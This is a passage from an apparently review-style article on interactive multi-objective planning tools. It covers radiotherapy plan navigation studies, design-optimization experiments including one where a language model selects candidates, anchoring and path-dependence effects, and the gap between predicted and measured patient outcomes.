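|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 12 brain tumours | Physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Müller and colleagues, 10 prostate cancers | Physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
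| The same prostate plans, judged by a second physician | First physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Kierkels and colleagues, 20 head and neck cancers | Novice planners | 40% | 60% | – |

Wala, Craft and colleagues (2013) got a very different result in *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*. Two physicians each rated all nine navigated plans above the approved ones. The approved plans came from older software, so navigation had more room to improve on them.

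In the first two rows, physicians compared the plans they had chosen two weeks earlier with a dosimetrist's, and more often preferred the dosimetrist's. The combined count is 12 to 5. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven, so this isn't strong evidence against the physicians' plans. But it doesn't support the idea that people who navigate for themselves end up with the plan they like best. The dosimetrists also used navigation software, so the study doesn't compare navigation with the older method. Müller and colleagues suggest that experienced dosimetrists already know what their physicians want. They also note that one slider per organ is a crude control, since reducing a hot spot in one place may lower the dose elsewhere in the same organ.

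Different users ended up with different plans. The physician's prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to high doses than the dosimetrist's but covered less of the target area. The physician's brain plans, by contrast, gave the brainstem a higher maximum dose. In one case, the physician overrode a brainstem dose limit that a dosimetrist would normally have respected, to treat the tumour more fully. Each patient had only one physician's plan and one dosimetrist's plan, so it is hard to separate the effect of profession from that of the individual. Physicians also disagree with each other. The two who judged the prostate plans had opposite leanings, and each found the plans equally good in two pairs, but not the same two pairs. Howard and colleagues cite research by Cagni and others in which radiation oncologists agreed with one another no better than they agreed with medical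 physicists, and individual raters were also inconsistent.

Some newer work reduces how much people have to navigate. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool for prostate only and male whole-pelvis plans* (2026) describes a system that runs the whole process automatically. Its plans were no worse than manual ones, and most needed only minor changes from a dosimetrist. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (Da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to compute hundreds of plans while the patient waits, so that the planner can navigate on the day of treatment.

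### Control and quality in design tools

The user of a navigation tool decides where to go next. A system can take over that decision too, and Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, tested what this does to the results and to the people involved. They asked 18 people with experience in interface design to adjust five settings of a web app, such as icon size and text size, to improve two objectives, such as speed and accuracy. Each person worked in three ways:

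- *Designer-led*: the person moved the sliders.
- *Optimizer-led*: an algorithm used the results so far to choose what to test next, and the person couldn't change its choice.
- *Cooperative*: the person could move the sliders or type a request. The algorithm then proposed eight candidates, and a language model picked the one that best fitted the request and explained why.

The optimizer found the best fronts, as measured by hypervolume. The cooperative version found worse ones, partly because following a designer's request can mean passing over the candidate that the algorithm rates highest. It did better than the designers working alone, but that lead could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People felt least in control with the optimizer in charge, and about equally in control in the other two versions. Despite its worse fronts, 12 of the 18 people liked the cooperative version best, and three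 chose each of the others.

The size of that sacrifice may not carry over to real design work. The study used simple, smooth formulas in place of the users who would normally test each design, and this kind of algorithm works well on such formulas. Participants also had to find several good tradeoffs rather than choose one, so the study measured the quality of the options they found without testing how well they would choose among them.

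In a second study, Niwa and colleagues had 12 people compare typed requests with an earlier tool in which users mark settings that the algorithm must avoid. Both methods produced about equally good Pareto fronts. Typing was less mentally demanding, but people felt more in control when marking forbidden settings, because they could see that the algorithm avoided them. One participant thought that about half of their typed requests were followed. A precise request, such as a score of at least 80, failed whenever none of the eight candidates met it.

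The system in *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (Song, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2025) inferred people's priorities from their actions instead of taking requests. Twelve participants wore headsets and arranged seven virtual windows, such as a music player and a messenger. When someone moved a window, the system calculated how the move had changed each of five objectives, including neck strain and ease of reach. It inferred the person's priorities from these changes, searched for new layouts using them, and rearranged all the windows. People moved fewer windows than when they arranged everything by hand or used a version that searched without priorities. They ranked the resulting layouts above that version's, but not reliably above their own manual ones. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly. People may have moved fewer windows because they were happy with the layout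 or because they had given up on it.

### Where the search starts

In 1997, John Buchanan and James Corner reported an *anchoring* effect in interactive methods, where the plan people started from could influence the plan they finished with. Loss aversion is one possible reason, because the plan on the screen can act as a reference point, much as a default does. Suppose the council member who gives homes a weight of 0.6 counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains. She always moves to the plan that looks most attractive from her current one, and stops when every move looks like a net loss.

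| Starting plan | Path | Final plan | Value to her, without loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A to B | B | 0.61 |
| B | Stays | B | 0.61 |
| C | Stays | C | 0.68 |
| D | Stays | D | 0.60 |
| E | E to C | C | 0.68 |
| F | F to B | B | 0.61 |

Her priorities are the same in every row, but she can approve any of three plans, depending on where she starts. She finds C, the best one for her, from only two of the six starting points. She also stops early, after at most one move, and would honestly report that nothing else looked better.

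The path a person takes through the alternatives can affect their final choice even when the starting point doesn't. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen found this *path dependence* in even swaps, where different sequences of swaps led to systematically different outcomes. In a large problem, the path also determines which plans a person sees.

Software can introduce its own anchor. In Howard and colleagues' study, the patient's existing plan served as the approximate centre of the new bank. This kept the search among medically sensible plans, but the planner was exploring plans close to a compromise somebody had already made. Designers working alone can also get stuck by repeatedly testing the same few ideas, which Niwa and colleagues call *fixation*. Some of their participants said the system's unexpected suggestions helped them out of it.

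### Telling learning from bias

People also learn during a search, which is one of the main arguments for interactive methods. Müller and colleagues recorded physicians remarking on how one dose rose as another fell, and one physician called a tradeoff "a good deal". One of Niwa and colleagues' participants discovered that adding adverts hurt user ratings less than expected. Besides learning what is possible, as these people did, a person can learn what she wants, such as how long she would wait to protect more homes. Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who developed Pareto Race, argued in a 1997 paper that research on these methods had neglected such behavioural questions.

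Learning and bias can produce the same record of choices. Suppose a member says at the start that homes matter most, begins her search at B, and approves B. She may have learned that she values speed more than she thought, or she may have stayed near her starting point and adjusted her reasons to match. Asking her won't show which happened, since she would probably give the same explanation in both cases.

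Returning to a discarded plan is slightly more informative. The loss-averse member in the table never does this, because she only moves to plans she would value more even without loss aversion. If a real member leaves B because she prefers C, then later returns because she prefers B, either her priorities have changed or one of her judgements was a mistake. But people also move sliders to see what happens, so a tool would have to record whether she preferred a plan or was only looking at it.

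A program that learns from a person's moves has to take a position on this. Song and colleagues' system gives later moves more weight. If $\delta_j^t$ is the change in objective $j$ in round $t$, its estimate after $T$ rounds is

$$\delta_j = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\delta_j^t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t}.$$

After three rounds, the last move counts for half of the estimate and the first for a sixth. This makes sense if people understand better what they want as they go, but if the search has been steering them towards a particular layout, the weighting strengthens that influence.

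An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people random starting points. For example, 60 people could search for a flood plan, with 20 starting at each of A, C and D. Random assignment makes the three groups' priorities similar on average. If people simply learn what they want, each plan should get about the same share of final choices in every group. If they behave like the member in the table, those who start at D will stay there and those who start at A will finish at B. Song and colleagues started all their methods from the same layout, so their comparison was fair but couldn't detect anchoring. Everyone in the new experiment would also have to search the same bank of plans, because random differences between banks, like those Howard and colleagues found, could be mistaken for differences between people.

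Someone who starts at D may learn different things than someone who starts at A, so different final plans wouldn't prove bias by themselves. The experimenter should next show each person the plans that the other groups reached. If a person who started at D switches as soon as she sees C, she probably hadn't considered C carefully. Repeating the comparison two weeks later, with the labels hidden as in Müller and colleagues' study, would test whether the preference lasts. Some people will still change their minds for unrelated reasons. Müller and colleagues mention that a physician who has recently seen a patient suffer a particular side effect may judge plans differently.

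### After the plan is approved

Researchers have mostly measured what they can record by the end of the session, such as time taken, doses, ratings and moves. None of the radiotherapy comparisons above followed patients to see whether the navigated plan led to better outcomes, and most couldn't have, because the patients had already been treated with another plan.

Predicted benefits are a weak substitute for measured patient outcomes. Kierkels and colleagues' navigated plans lowered the average dose to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour from 28 to 23 Gy. According to a statistical model, this would reduce the risk of dry mouth from 27% to 19%. Yet the oncologists slightly preferred the other plans in side-by-side comparisons. They may have valued something the model leaves out, or given too little weight to dry mouth. Telling which would require data on the patients' later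 health.

Howard and colleagues come closer to an answer by comparing their doses with those in DARS, a randomized trial in which patients reported how well they could swallow. In that trial, sparing the throat muscles lowered the typical dose by 7.5 Gy in the upper muscles and 21.4 Gy in the lower ones. Swallowing scores improved by 7.2 points, less than the 10 points the researchers had hoped for. Navigation lowered the same doses by only 2.0 and 3.4 Gy, so Howard and colleagues expect a modest effect on patients. The effect may be even smaller for patients in general, because their study excluded people whose existing plans already met the limits for these muscles. Navigation also made the dose to the target areas less even, and three of the ten plans fell slightly short of full coverage in the area receiving the lowest prescribed dose.

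Patients live with the result, but they don't move the sliders in any of these studies. Howard and colleagues suggest that oncologists could use the software to discuss tradeoffs with patients. Researchers could randomly assign patients to such a discussion or to the clinic's usual plan, then ask them a year later how well they can swallow and whether they would make the same tradeoff again.
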